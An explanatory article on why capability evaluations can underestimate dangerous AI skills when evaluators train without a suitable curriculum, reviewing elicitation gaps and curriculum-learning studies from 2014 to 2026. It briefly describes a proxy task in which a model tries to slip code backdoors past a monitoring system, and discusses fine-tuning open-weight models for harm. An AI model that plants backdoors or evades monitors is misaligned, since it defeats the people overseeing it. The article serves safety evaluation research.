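# Curriculum training and the underestimation of dangerous capabilities in AI evaluations

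## What a capability evaluation measures, and what a curriculum is

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. AI developers, government institutes and outside researchers run these tests to judge whether a model could cause serious harm, for instance by breaking into computer systems or helping a novice make a biological weapon. Some evaluators first train the model on the dangerous task, as a determined criminal might, and then score it. A low score after this training may suggest that the model cannot do the task, but it does not prove it.

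That conclusion may be premature, because neural networks sometimes fail to learn a task from examples of that task alone but learn it when training also includes easier versions, in suitable proportions and at a suitable pace. Machine learning researchers call a planned progression from easier to harder training material a curriculum. An evaluator who trains without one may get a low score that reflects the training more than the model's capability, and may clear a model that someone else could make dangerous. Experiments on how often this happens do not all agree.

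### How a network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function that consists of layers of simple units. Each connection between two units has a strength, its weight, and the weights together determine what the network outputs. Training sets them. The trainer gives the network an example with a known answer, say a sum, and computes the loss, a number that is high when the network assigned the correct answer a low probability. Calculus then yields the gradient, which gives for every weight the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved a little. Gradient descent moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

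$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $L$ is the loss on the current batch of examples, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. A training run repeats this step thousands or millions of times.

Each training step uses only the current batch, so changing the choice or order of examples changes the path the weights take. The path matters because the loss of a deep network resembles a landscape with many valleys, and gradient descent only moves downhill from its current position. It can settle in a poor valley when a far better one exists elsewhere. When a network fails to learn a task, there may still be a setting of its weights that performs the task well but that training did not reach.

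The models behind chatbots learn in stages. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, developers first pre-train a model on enormous quantities of text and other data, which takes weeks or months and yields a base model with broad knowledge. Fine-tuning then trains this model further on a narrower set of examples or rewards. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and the training raises the probability of those that earn a reward. When a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or coding, this is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but fine-tuning one can cost a small fraction of that, so both evaluators and other people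 can afford it.

### The four steps of an evaluation

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an analysis by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, divides a capability evaluation into four steps. Evaluators first specify a risk metric, a number that tracks the harm they worry about, such as how many backdoors (hidden entrances for an attacker) a model plants in a company's code each month. Since they cannot let the harm happen to count it, they then construct a proxy task that resembles it. In the backdoor example, the model works on programming problems and tries to slip a backdoor past a monitoring system. The third step is elicitation, which uses prompting, tools and extra training to bring out the model's best performance before scoring. For backdoors, a red team (people who play the attacker) writes prompts that steer the model towards promising attacks; other evaluators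 fine-tune the model on the task itself. Finally, the evaluators extrapolate from the proxy score to a cautious estimate of the risk metric.

If the red team elicited only half of what the model could do, the extrapolation starts from that half, and careful statistics afterwards cannot recover the rest.

Capability evaluation results affect which safeguards AI companies apply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how several companies have published safety frameworks based on if-then commitments. Under these commitments, a company tightens its security and its controls on use if a model turns out to give novices meaningful help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If the model scores low, the condition is not met and the stronger safeguards stay off. In 2025 some developers turned on heightened safeguards anyway, because they could not rule out that further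 evaluation would show that their models met the condition.

### One recipe gives a lower bound

Call everything that the evaluator chooses about a training run the training recipe: the data, their order, the reward, the method, the learning rate and the length. Write $S(r)$ for the model's score on the proxy task after training with recipe $r$, and $c(r)$ for what the recipe costs. The model's capability within a budget $B$ is then the best score that any affordable recipe produces:

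$$C(B) = \max_{r \,:\, c(r) \le B} S(r)$$

An evaluator who tries a single recipe $r_0$ within the budget $B$ observes $S(r_0)$. Since $C(B)$ is the maximum score over all recipes within that budget, $S(r_0) \le C(B)$. The difference, $C(B) - S(r_0)$, is the elicitation gap. It is zero if $r_0$ is the best recipe, and otherwise the evaluator cannot determine its size from the score alone. In practice, $r_0$ is often a default recipe, one that the evaluator has not adapted to the task.

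To release a model on the grounds that it is incapable, a developer has to know that $C(B)$ lies below some danger line. This requires an upper bound on $C(B)$, but an evaluation score is only a lower bound. A high score does show capability on the proxy task, since one successful run is enough to prove that the model can do it.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) generalizes this asymmetry. It argues that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds, because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation is optimal. In its example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow flaws in CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws. Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that surrounds a model and lets it work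 through a task, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when it had several. Project Naptime did not retrain the model, so the example shows that large elicitation gaps occur, but not how large a gap a poor training recipe tends to cause. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) had already listed capabilities unknown to the research community among the limitations of evaluation, and called evaluation necessary but not sufficient.

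Redwood Research, by contrast, defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound. The two positions are closer than they sound. An evaluator can claim an upper bound by arguing that no recipe within the budget would do much better. Redwood sets out conditions for such an argument but concedes that the effectiveness of elicitation is "a messy empirical question". Barnett and Thiergart accept that, for misuse by people, evaluators need only be better than attackers at bringing out dangerous performance, but they doubt that evaluators currently are.

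The formula needs a budget because almost any skill would count without one, since unlimited money could buy a new model. A useful budget covers computing time, training examples and expert hours. It must also be set for a particular attacker, because a lone amateur and a state intelligence service have very different values of $B$. The maximum somewhat overstates what an attacker can achieve, because it assumes that they find the best recipe without spending any of the budget on failed attempts. Real attackers have to spend some of it on the search, unless someone has published the recipe.

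### Present, latent and learnable skills

A model's capability within a budget includes what it does when simply asked, as well as its latent and learnable skills. A latent skill is one the model already has but does not show, and that a little training can bring out. For example, a model that learned a good deal of chemistry in pre-training and later learned to refuse chemistry questions has a latent skill in chemistry. A learnable skill is one the model lacks but could acquire within the stated budget.

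A latent skill and an absent one can produce identical scores before training, and fine-tuning can raise both (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026). *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* proposes to tell them apart by measuring how much predictive information, in bits, the model takes from the training examples into its weights. The distinction matters because a latent skill may need very little data and computing to surface, which puts it within reach of people with limited resources, whereas teaching a missing skill presents a higher and more predictable barrier.

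Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, draw the boundary differently, through what they call accessible support: the behaviours that a model can practically produce within finite budgets for sampling, search and training. They reserve the word elicitation for training that makes such behaviours more frequent, and call it creation when training enlarges the set. (Evaluators commonly use "elicitation" for both.) Their mathematics shows why the distinction bites. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for drifting away from the original model. The ideal outcome of such training multiplies the original probability $p_0(y)$ of each answer $y$ by a factor that depends on its reward $R(y)$:

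$$q(y) \propto p_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The odds of a correct answer then rise by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000. A model that was right once in a thousand attempts ends up right about 96% of the time. A model that was right once in a trillion attempts ends up right about twice in a hundred million. Real training fares worse than the ideal in the second case, because it has to stumble on a correct answer before it can reward one. The once-in-a-thousand skill was latent. The other is out of reach for this recipe, though a different recipe might build it up through intermediate tasks, in which case it was learnable all along.

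How much learnable skills matter depends on who can train the model. If a developer keeps the weights private and offers only a chat window, outsiders can write prompts but cannot run gradient descent. Some developers sell fine-tuning access to closed models, which lets outsiders do some training. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and train it without restriction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can fine-tune such a model for harmful purposes and that the developer can never recall it. Barnett and Thiergart observe that attackers are then in essentially the same position as the evaluators, and the same is true if someone steals the weights.

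Release also changes the set of recipes, because the maximum now includes any that researchers invent in the following years. Redwood Research doubts that any developer could find a substitute for the whole machine-learning community. An evaluation that looks only for latent skills may be adequate for a closed model with no fine-tuning access, but for an open model it omits skills that an outsider could teach the model with enough time.

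### Where curricula come from

Starting with easy material is common in schools and animal training, and the idea entered neural network research through work on how children learn language. Elman (1993), in *Learning and development in neural networks*, trained a small recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word and retains a trace of the earlier words, to predict the next word in an artificial language. The language had subject-verb agreement and allowed relative clauses inside relative clauses. The network failed to master the full language when trained on all of it from the start, and networks with other architectures and training settings also failed.

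Elman then split the training into five phases. The network began with 10,000 simple sentences. Complex sentences made up 25%, 50% and 75% of the material in the next three phases, and all of it in the last. On this schedule the network learned the grammar and could handle new sentences. A second version, which also worked, left the sentences unchanged and limited the network's memory instead, at first wiping it after every third or fourth word and then lengthening the span phase by phase. Elman added that starting small hurts learning on some problems, and that a network with only part of the data can get stuck on a wrong generalization.

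Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*, gave the approach its usual name and a formal definition, while acknowledging that Rohde and Plaut had seriously questioned Elman's conclusions in 1999. Let $P(z)$ be the target distribution, the mix of examples on which the network must finally do well. At each stage $\lambda$, which runs from 0 to 1, every example $z$ has a weight $W_\lambda(z)$ between 0 and 1, and the trainer draws examples from

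$$Q_\lambda(z) \propto W_\lambda(z)\, P(z)$$

The sequence is a curriculum if the weights never fall, the variety of the examples (their entropy) keeps rising, and every weight ends at 1, so that training finishes on the target distribution. In the simplest case, the trainer starts with a small set of easy examples and keeps adding harder ones.

Their experiment on shapes includes a control that many later studies lack. A network had to sort small images into rectangles, ellipses and triangles, and the easy set held only squares, circles and equilateral triangles. Training ran for at most 256 passes through the data, and the best results came from spending the first 128 on the easy set. Because the network with the curriculum had seen more examples in total than the one it was compared with, Bengio and colleagues also trained a network on both sets together, in no particular order. Its error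 was still significantly higher than the curriculum network's, so the order helped beyond the extra examples. The benefit was modest, with typical errors all between 15% and 21%, and the network could learn the task without a curriculum. The effect was much weaker than Elman's, where the schedule determined whether the network learned at all.

Later work reduced the definition to two parts, which *A Survey on Curriculum Learning* (2020) calls the difficulty measurer, which ranks the examples from easy to hard, and the training scheduler, which decides what to use when. *Disentangling Curriculum Learning in NLP* (Toborek, Seiffarth and colleagues, 2026) classified 107 strategies from 90 papers on language processing and found that the label covers quite different procedures, so two papers on "curriculum learning" can have tested almost nothing in common. Difficulty can mean the length of a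 sentence or the model's current loss on it, in which case the ranking shifts as the model improves. Some schedules discard each batch of easy examples for good, some keep every example once it has been introduced, and others use all the examples from the start and change only the emphasis.

### Three baselines, with addition as the example

A claim that a curriculum helps is a claim that it beats something else. Take a network that must learn to add two nine-digit numbers. Let the number of digits be the measure of difficulty, and allow 900,000 training sums. Zaremba and Sutskever (2014), in *Learning to Execute*, worked with a task of this kind, and their schedules supply the three baselines against which researchers most often judge a curriculum:

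| Schedule | First 100,000 sums | Last 100,000 sums | Nine-digit sums in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target-only training | nine digits | nine digits | 900,000 |
| Mixed training | one to nine digits, at random | one to nine digits, at random | about 100,000 |
| Naive curriculum | one digit | nine digits | 100,000 |

Target-only training uses only examples as hard as the test. It is the orthodox choice in statistics, where the usual advice is to make the training data match the test data. Mixed training uses easy and hard examples together in random order. The naive curriculum starts with one-digit sums, moves up a digit at a time and leaves the shorter sums behind. (The equal stages in the table are a simplification: Zaremba and Sutskever moved up whenever the network stopped improving.)

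With equal stages, mixed training and the naive curriculum contain the same kinds of sums in the same amounts and differ only in order. Comparing target-only with mixed training measures the effect of adding easier examples, and comparing mixed training with the naive curriculum measures the effect of ordering them. An experimenter who compares a curriculum only with target-only training cannot separate these two effects. Outside help, such as showing the network the carried digits or a worked solution, gives it information about how to add that no selection of bare sums provides directly.

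In a tailored curriculum, the trainer chooses the easier tasks, the mixture and the pace to suit the target and the learner. Zaremba and Sutskever's best schedule combined the mixed and naive schedules, and a small network trained with it reached 99% accuracy on nine-digit addition.

Papers often report a gain over "standard training", but the phrase has no fixed meaning. Zaremba and Sutskever's baseline without a curriculum is target-only training. In the survey *Curriculum Learning* (Soviany, Ionescu and colleagues, 2021), the standard approach is random shuffling of the data, which amounts to mixed training whenever the data set holds both easy and hard examples. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) explains that the usual baseline in reinforcement learning is an agent that learns the target task from scratch. An evaluator may be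 able to reproduce a gain over target-only training just by broadening the training set, which is easy to try, whereas reproducing a gain over mixed training requires the right order and pace, which can take many trial runs to find.

Studies also differ in how they count training time. Narvekar and colleagues distinguish studies that leave out the time spent on easier tasks from studies that include it. Only the second method fits the formula for capability within a budget. In the addition example, 800,000 of the naive curriculum's 900,000 sums use shorter numbers, so a comparison that leaves those out compares two different budgets.

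## Teaching a small network to run programs (2014)

Zaremba and Sutskever treated nine-digit addition as a side task. They mainly wanted to know whether a neural network could read a short program, one character at a time, and write down the number it prints. Target-only training gave weak results, and the obvious remedy, a naive curriculum, sometimes did even worse. A schedule that mixed easy and hard programs did better than both. An evaluator who had tried only target-only training and a naive curriculum would have underestimated the network.

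### The network and its tasks

They used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network with a set of memory cells. After each character $t$, the network updates its cells $c$ and its output $h$:

$$c_t = f \odot c_{t-1} + i \odot g, \qquad h_t = o \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

Here $g$ is new content, and $f$, $i$ and $o$ are gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at each step. The gate $f$ sets how much old content stays, $i$ sets how much new content enters, and $o$ sets how much the cells pass on. The symbol $\odot$ means cell-by-cell multiplication. The network had two layers of 400 cells and about 2.5 million weights. It read each program once and could not look back, so whatever it needed later had to fit in this fixed number of cells.

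A program of the kind it read looks like this:

```
a=2315
for x in range(6):
    a+=1042
c=(a-3127)
print((c+4806))
```

The program starts from 2,315, adds 1,042 six times to reach 8,567, subtracts 3,127, adds 4,806, and prints 10246. The network would have to produce those five digits and a full stop. Nobody programmed it to treat "+" as addition or 7 as the number after 6. The characters are arbitrary symbols to an untrained network, so the task would be just as hard if every program were written in the same substitution cipher.

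Two settings controlled the difficulty. Length is the number of digits in the program's numbers, and nesting is the number of times the program generator may combine operations. The program above has length 4 and nesting 3. The generator used addition, subtraction, multiplication, variables, if-statements and loops, but no loops inside loops. It also kept loop counts and one side of every multiplication small, because general multiplication takes more computation than a single pass over the text allows.

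Two simpler tasks made the results easier to interpret. In one, the network added two numbers of equal length. In the other, it read a string of 5 to 65 digits and repeated it from memory.

### Four schedules

Suppose the test programs have length 4 and nesting 3, like the example. The baseline schedule is target-only training, so every training program has these settings too.

The naive schedule starts at length 1 and nesting 1, with programs such as `print((4+7))`. Each time the network stops improving on held-out programs, length increases by 1, up to 4. Nesting then rises to 2 and length returns to 1. The network reaches programs like the example only at the twelfth stage.

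The mix schedule picks a length from 1 to 4 and a nesting from 1 to 3 at random for every program. All twelve combinations are equally common throughout, so about one program in twelve is as hard as the test.

The combined schedule generates each program by either the naive rule or the mix rule. Programs from the naive rule start easy and get harder as training goes on, while the mix rule includes both easy and hard programs throughout.

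### Results and their limits

On programs, the combined schedule gave the highest accuracy at every setting of length and nesting that Zaremba and Sutskever tried. The naive schedule fell below the baseline at some settings. On 9-digit addition, the combined schedule reached 99% accuracy, and the naive schedule scored far lower.

The results for memorization were different. Combined and mix both beat the baseline and the naive schedule every time, but combined did not always beat mix. Most of the benefit on this task came from including easier examples in the training set, and ordering them reliably added little. Presenting the digits in reverse also helped, as did presenting them twice. An evaluator who tries only one input format may therefore miss performance that no schedule would recover.

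Zaremba and Sutskever scored each output character separately, so a wrong answer could receive partial credit. For one program of length 6 and nesting 3, the right answer was 6953514 and the network trained on the mix schedule gave 6993124. This was off by almost 40,000, but five of its eight characters, counting the full stop, were correct. Zaremba and Sutskever also used teacher forcing, which means that the network received the correct earlier digits before it predicted the next one. They acknowledged that the scores would almost surely have been lower without this help.

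The 99% accuracy on addition holds up fairly well against this objection. Teacher forcing makes no difference when the network predicts every character of an answer correctly, and the sum of two 9-digit numbers has at most eleven characters, including the full stop. Even if every wrong character fell in a different answer, about 89% of the answers would be entirely correct.

A second limit is that no test program was longer or more deeply nested than those in training. Zaremba and Sutskever pointed out that a network could score well on such a test without learning to add, for instance by memorizing the sums of all two-digit numbers and applying them piece by piece. They did not know how much their network relied on such shortcuts.

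The schedules may also have used different amounts of compute. Training on programs stopped when the learning rate, which shrank as progress stalled, fell below 0.001, rather than after a fixed number of examples. The results show that the choice of schedule mattered a great deal, but they do not measure the elicitation gap at a fixed amount of compute.

### Why a naive curriculum might fail

Zaremba and Sutskever attribute this to how the network uses its memory. To add two 5-digit numbers, the network has to store at least five digits before it can output anything. Training doesn't reward leaving memory cells empty, and spreading the digits over the whole memory may well be the most accurate way to store them. The network then has no free space for 6-digit numbers and has to compress its old representation, which may be hard to do through the small steps of gradient descent. The combined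 schedule includes some long numbers from the start, so the network never learns a layout that uses all its memory for short ones.

They called this a plausible explanation but compared only accuracies, which does not test it directly. A direct test would measure something inside the network, such as how many cells carry each digit before and after an increase in length.

Forgetting is a simpler explanation that also fits those accuracies. The combined schedule shows the network harder examples in advance, but it also keeps easier ones in training at later stages, and the naive schedule does neither. Each time the naive schedule increases nesting, it drops long numbers from training for several stages, and the network may lose some of its ability to handle them.

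### Keeping hard examples in the mixture

A year later, *Reinforcement Learning Neural Turing Machines* (Zaremba and Sutskever, 2015) provided some evidence that the hard examples matter. A Neural Turing Machine is a network that learns to read and write an external memory. The paper's version moves along tapes of symbols step by step and learns its moves by reinforcement learning. Its tasks included copying a string and writing it backwards. Without a curriculum, the network failed completely on strings longer than about five symbols.

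The network needed a curriculum to learn all five of the set tasks, and for three of them it also needed a direct route for copying symbols from the input to the memory and the output. Sorting and long addition remained too hard.

Their curriculum has a current level, which rises by one when the network's error falls below 20%. Each training example gets its difficulty from one of three rules, two of which use a random number $e$ that equals 1 half the time, 2 a quarter of the time, 3 an eighth of the time and so on:

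| Share of examples | Difficulty | If the current level is 3 out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | any level, all equally likely | 1 to 10 |
| 25% | any level from 1 up to the current level plus $e$ | usually 1 to 4 or 1 to 5 |
| 65% | the current level plus $e$ | 4 half the time, 5 a quarter of the time |

At level 3, most training examples come from slightly beyond the current level, and at least 1% still come from level 10. Zaremba and Sutskever had not tuned these percentages, but they found the curriculum much less effective when they stopped reserving a share of the examples for the hardest levels. Learning also consistently failed when the level rose several times in quick succession, so they required at least 100 training steps between increases.

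In *Neural Random-Access Machines*, Kurach, Andrychowicz and Sutskever (2015) used the same 10%, 25% and 65% rule and credited it to the 2014 work on programs. Their network handled pointers, numbers that give the location of other numbers in memory. On five easy tasks, such as copying or reversing a list, many training settings led to zero error. On five harder ones, such as following a chain of pointers to the right item, most settings never got past the first level of the curriculum, where the error stayed at 50% to 70%.

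Even with the best settings found, only about 11% of runs reached zero error, and the runs differed only in their random starting weights. Without random noise added to the gradients, about 1% did. If each run has an 11% chance of success, five runs will all fail 56% of the time, and twenty runs will all fail about 10% of the time. An evaluator could therefore have the right curriculum and settings and still conclude, after a few attempts, that the network cannot learn the task.

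### Later tests on recurrent networks

Collier and Beel's *An Empirical Comparison of Syllabuses for Curriculum Learning* (2018) helps separate the effect of seeing hard examples early from the effect of protecting against forgetting. One of their schedules drew 90% of its examples from the current level and 10% from earlier levels. Another, modelled on the combined schedule, drew 80% from the current level and 20% from all levels, including later ones. They trained LSTMs ten times with each schedule on three tasks: copying a sequence, copying it several times over, and recalling which item followed a given item in a list. The LSTMs trained on the schedule that included later levels reached a lower error on all three tasks. This result fits the memory explanation better than an explanation based on forgetting alone, although Collier and Beel did not examine the cells either.

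No schedule was best on every task. On plain copying, target-only training was 2.2 times as fast as the next fastest schedule. On repeated copying, target-only training failed in the time allowed, while even the naive curriculum succeeded, and was 3.5 times as fast as mixed training. The network learned the recall task only with an automatic schedule, which favoured whichever level gave the largest drop in loss after a training step.

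Graves, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) introduced that automatic method in *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*. Their LSTMs also failed to learn repeated copying from the hardest examples alone, but mixed training was "a surprisingly strong benchmark". They suspected that a random mixture works partly like a curriculum, because the tasks on which the network is improving fastest produce the largest gradients and so dominate training until the network has learned them. If so, an evaluator can get some of the benefit of a curriculum by adding easier examples, though some training steps will be wasted on tasks that the network has already learned or can't yet learn.

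*Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues, 2017) repeated the 9-digit addition experiment with automatic schedules, several of which outperformed the combined schedule. These schedules favoured the lengths on which accuracy was changing fastest, whether rising or falling, so that the network went back to skills it was losing. When the two numbers could differ in length, the advantage shrank and mixed training was competitive, so a slight change in how the examples vary can determine whether an automatic schedule is worth using.

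Training can fail more abruptly on other memory tasks. In *Understanding and Controlling Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019), a network saw an image of a digit and had to remember the digit until it was signaled to report it. With direct training, the network answered "null" every time, and further training did not help. It could learn the task when the delays were short or there were few digits.

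*Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (Boesch and Wee, 2026) reports a similar result in modern recurrent networks. The network read four pairs of symbols, then a long stretch of distracting symbols, then the first half of one pair, and had to supply the second half. Under direct training it scored 2.1%, about chance. With a curriculum that varied the distance between the pairs and the question, the same architecture scored 100%, and the share of successful runs rose from 1 in 10 to 7 in 10.

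With sequences of 512 symbols, all six runs failed when the schedule lengthened the distance at fixed times, but all six succeeded when it lengthened the distance only while the network's accuracy held up. Boesch and Wee attribute the original failure to interference from the distractors when training gives the network few answers to learn from, rather than to a shortage of memory. This mechanism differs from the one Zaremba and Sutskever proposed, which suggests that a curriculum can help for more than one reason, even among recurrent networks.

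### What changed with transformers

The memory explanation does not apply easily to transformers, the networks behind today's language models. An LSTM has to fit everything it has read into a fixed set of cells. A transformer has much less need to compress what it has read, because its attention heads can fetch information from earlier positions in the text. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) offers another explanation for a task that requires several lookups in a row. The heads appeared one after another during training, with later heads building on earlier ones. Easier lookups within the training data may let the network learn such a chain one head at a time.

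In *Code Execution with Pre-trained Language Models* (2023), Liu, Lu and colleagues trained a transformer to execute programs. They kept some easy examples in training but dropped the rule that hard ones must be included from the start. They first trained the model on about 9 million single-line programs, then kept the 3 million on which it did worst and added programs from a Python tutorial, and finally added programs from coding competitions. The model also learned to write out each executed line with the values of the variables. Because it had this help as well as a curriculum, its performance is weak evidence of what the curriculum achieved by itself.

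Naïr, Yamani and colleagues (2024) ran the closest transformer counterpart to the 2014 experiment in *Curriculum Learning for Small Code Language Models*. They generated 1.2 million short Python programs, sorted them into three levels of difficulty, and trained transformers with about a million weights to predict what the programs print. Every schedule had 120,000 training steps. The model got credit only if it wrote the entire answer correctly by itself, which removes the problem with teacher forcing.

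| Schedule | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard programs only | | | 61.8% | |
| All levels shuffled | 80.4% | 76.1% | 67.2% | 74.6% |
| One level at a time | 46.5% | 70.7% | 70.5% | 62.6% |
| Add levels, keep all earlier ones | 82.6% | 77.7% | 70.1% | 76.8% |
| Add levels, keep the harder half of earlier ones | 82.8% | 80.8% | 74.0% | 79.2% |

Training on one level at a time, a naive curriculum, again gave the worst overall result, mostly because the model did poorly on easy programs, which it had stopped practising. On hard programs, the naive curriculum beat target-only training by almost nine points and mixed training by three. For an evaluator who cares only about the hardest tasks, it would have been an improvement here, though it was not reliably one in 2014.

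The best schedule introduced hard programs only in its last stage, after 50,000 steps, so hard examples from the start were not essential. It is unknown whether they would have helped, because Naïr and colleagues did not test anything like the combined schedule. They tried several stage lengths for the curricula and reported the best, and they reset the learning rate at each stage but not during shuffled training. Some of the gain may come from those choices. When they fine-tuned Code Llama 7B, a pre-trained model with 7 billion weights, the best schedule raised accuracy from 81.3% to 85.2%. This elicitation gap is real but far smaller than the gap between a network that cannot add and one that can.

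Larger gaps occur in transformers. In *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on number sequences in which each term follows from the two before it by one of several rules. The model had to infer the rule from the sequence. When they trained on all the rules together, no model mastered more than four, even with more layers or wider ones. They then started with two rules and added another whenever accuracy reached 95%, keeping all the earlier rules in training. Trained this way, a two-layer model learned five rules and a four-layer model learned ten.

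Joint training here is mixed training, so the improvement comes from the order, not from extra easy material. The curriculum also left out rules from later stages, contrary to the 2014 advice. In a related experiment with two rules, adding the second rule initially lowered accuracy on the first, but that accuracy recovered as training continued. Keeping the old rules in training was enough to let the network reorganize, at least on this task.

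For larger language models, the best schedule still varies with the task. *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics* (2026) compared three schedules on three tasks. Going from easy to hard did best on Sudoku, scoring 0.205 against 0.164 for random order. A mixed schedule did best on synthetic mathematics problems, and random order did best on code. Mathematicians have since proved that transformers need easier examples for certain composition tasks. On deductive reasoning, however, *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) found no dependable advantage in ordering examples by difficulty.

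## Composition tasks where mathematics shows that easier examples are needed

For a few tasks, mathematicians have proved that a broad class of training methods needs an impossibly large number of examples if every example is as hard as the test, and far fewer if the training set also includes easier ones. These proofs largely rule out the objection that a network that failed after target-only training would have succeeded with a longer run or a better learning rate. All of these tasks are compositions, meaning chains of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before.

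### Representing a solution and finding one

A network can represent a task if some setting of its weights performs it. It can learn the task if training reaches such a setting from the starting weights with a practical amount of data and computation. Writing down suitable weights is enough to prove that a network can represent a task. Learning is harder to guarantee, because gradient descent has to reach such weights in small steps.

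Composition tasks can have solutions that a search by small improvements cannot find. A combination lock with four dials has the same property. Some setting opens it, but turning one dial to the right number changes nothing until the other three are also right, so the search has no first improvement to build on.

### Composing hidden and visible permutations

Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, study a task called $k$-fold composition. It uses permutations, rules that reshuffle $N$ items by sending each one to a different place. The network receives a starting item $x$ and $k$ permutations, $\sigma_1$ to $\sigma_k$. It must alternate these with another $k$ permutations, $\pi_1$ to $\pi_k$, which stay the same throughout training but never appear in the input:

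$$f(\sigma, x) = (\sigma_k \circ \pi_k \circ \cdots \circ \sigma_1 \circ \pi_1)(x)$$

The rightmost permutation acts first. Here is a small instance with three items and $k = 2$:

| Order | Permutation | 1 goes to | 2 goes to | 3 goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $\pi_1$ (hidden) | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Second | $\sigma_1$ (in the input) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Third | $\pi_2$ (hidden) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Fourth | $\sigma_2$ (in the input) | 2 | 1 | 3 |

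Starting from item 1, the first permutation leads to 2, the second to 3, the third to 1 and the fourth to 2, so the answer is 2. The network sees only the two $\sigma$ rows, the starting item and, during training, the answer. Wang and colleagues compare the task to a question that requires both reading and background knowledge. If a text states that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, a reader needs to know that quarterbacks play football to work out when John plays.

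A transformer can represent this task with $\log_2 k + 1$ layers when $k$ is a power of two, so five layers are enough for 16-fold composition. Each round applies one hidden permutation and then one visible permutation. The first layer computes each round separately, for every possible starting item at once. Each later layer combines adjacent results in pairs, so each result covers two rounds after the second layer, four after the third, eight after the fourth and all sixteen after the fifth.

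Wang and colleagues analyse the problem of finding those weights from 16-fold examples alone, using a standard model of learning that never shows the learner individual examples. The learner makes statistical queries, each of which returns the average of some quantity over all examples, accurate only to within a set tolerance. Gradient descent works in much the same way, since a gradient is an average over a batch, and a batch of $n$ examples estimates an average to within about $1/\sqrt{n}$.

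A learner of this kind, given only full-length examples, provably needs either a number of queries or a degree of precision that grows exponentially with $k$, like $N^{ck}$ for some positive constant $c$. If its number of queries grows no faster than some fixed power of $N$ and $k$, it needs exponentially many examples.

With five items and $k = 16$, there are about $2 \times 10^{33}$ possible sets of hidden permutations, but 200 random examples would almost certainly rule out every set except the right one. A learner with unlimited time could therefore find the right set by testing each in turn. A learner that works from averages can't improve gradually, because partial progress doesn't raise its score. A network with fifteen of the sixteen hidden permutations right and a random guess for the last would, on average, answer correctly no more often than chance.

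The bound means that no such learner can quickly learn every hidden permutation in the family. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) points out that theorems of this type usually do not establish how hard any one fixed function is to learn.

### Adding shorter compositions

Wang and colleagues then proved that gradient descent can learn the task under two training schemes that include shorter compositions. One is a curriculum that begins with single rounds and repeatedly doubles the length until it reaches $k$. The other trains on all of these lengths at once. In both cases, roughly $k^4 N^6$ examples are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. That can still be a large number, but doubling $k$ multiplies it by only 16 and squares the exponential bound for target-only training.

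The second scheme needs easy examples, but the data don't have to be sorted by length. Later layers receive no useful gradient until the earlier ones have learned their part, so the network learns shorter examples before longer ones anyway.

An evaluator could therefore skip the schedule here, but would still have to know which easier tasks to include. Wang and colleagues chose doubling lengths because they match the way the layers build up the solution. In a single-round example, the network is given $\sigma_i$ and the answer $\sigma_i(\pi_i(x))$, so undoing $\sigma_i$ gives the hidden permutation's value, $\pi_i(x)$. Short examples like this therefore come close to outside help, since their answers supply intermediate results that the full task keeps hidden.

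The proofs also simplify training by fixing some weights in advance to fit the known solution and taking one very large gradient step at a time. To check that the result does not depend on these choices, Wang and colleagues also trained a standard transformer with a standard optimizer on 4-fold composition. It learned the task from 100,000 examples that mixed 1-fold, 2-fold and 4-fold compositions, but failed when all the examples were 4-fold.

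### The cycle task

An earlier paper also tested the order of the examples. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers from scratch on a puzzle about graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. Each puzzle has $2n$ points, linked into either two separate rings of $n$ points or one ring of $2n$. The network must decide whether two marked points lie on the same ring. In the single ring, the marked points are always directly opposite each other, so every puzzle of a given size is equally hard.

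The network reads the links in shuffled order. Any $n - 1$ of them look the same in both cases, so the network has to combine at least $n$ links to do better than chance. Abbe and colleagues call this minimum number of inputs the globality of a task. They conjecture that an ordinary transformer can efficiently learn to beat chance only if the globality stays constant as the problem grows. They prove, under technical assumptions, that gradient descent fails on a variant with three rings. That theorem is about one task rather than a whole family, so the objection about worst cases has less force here.

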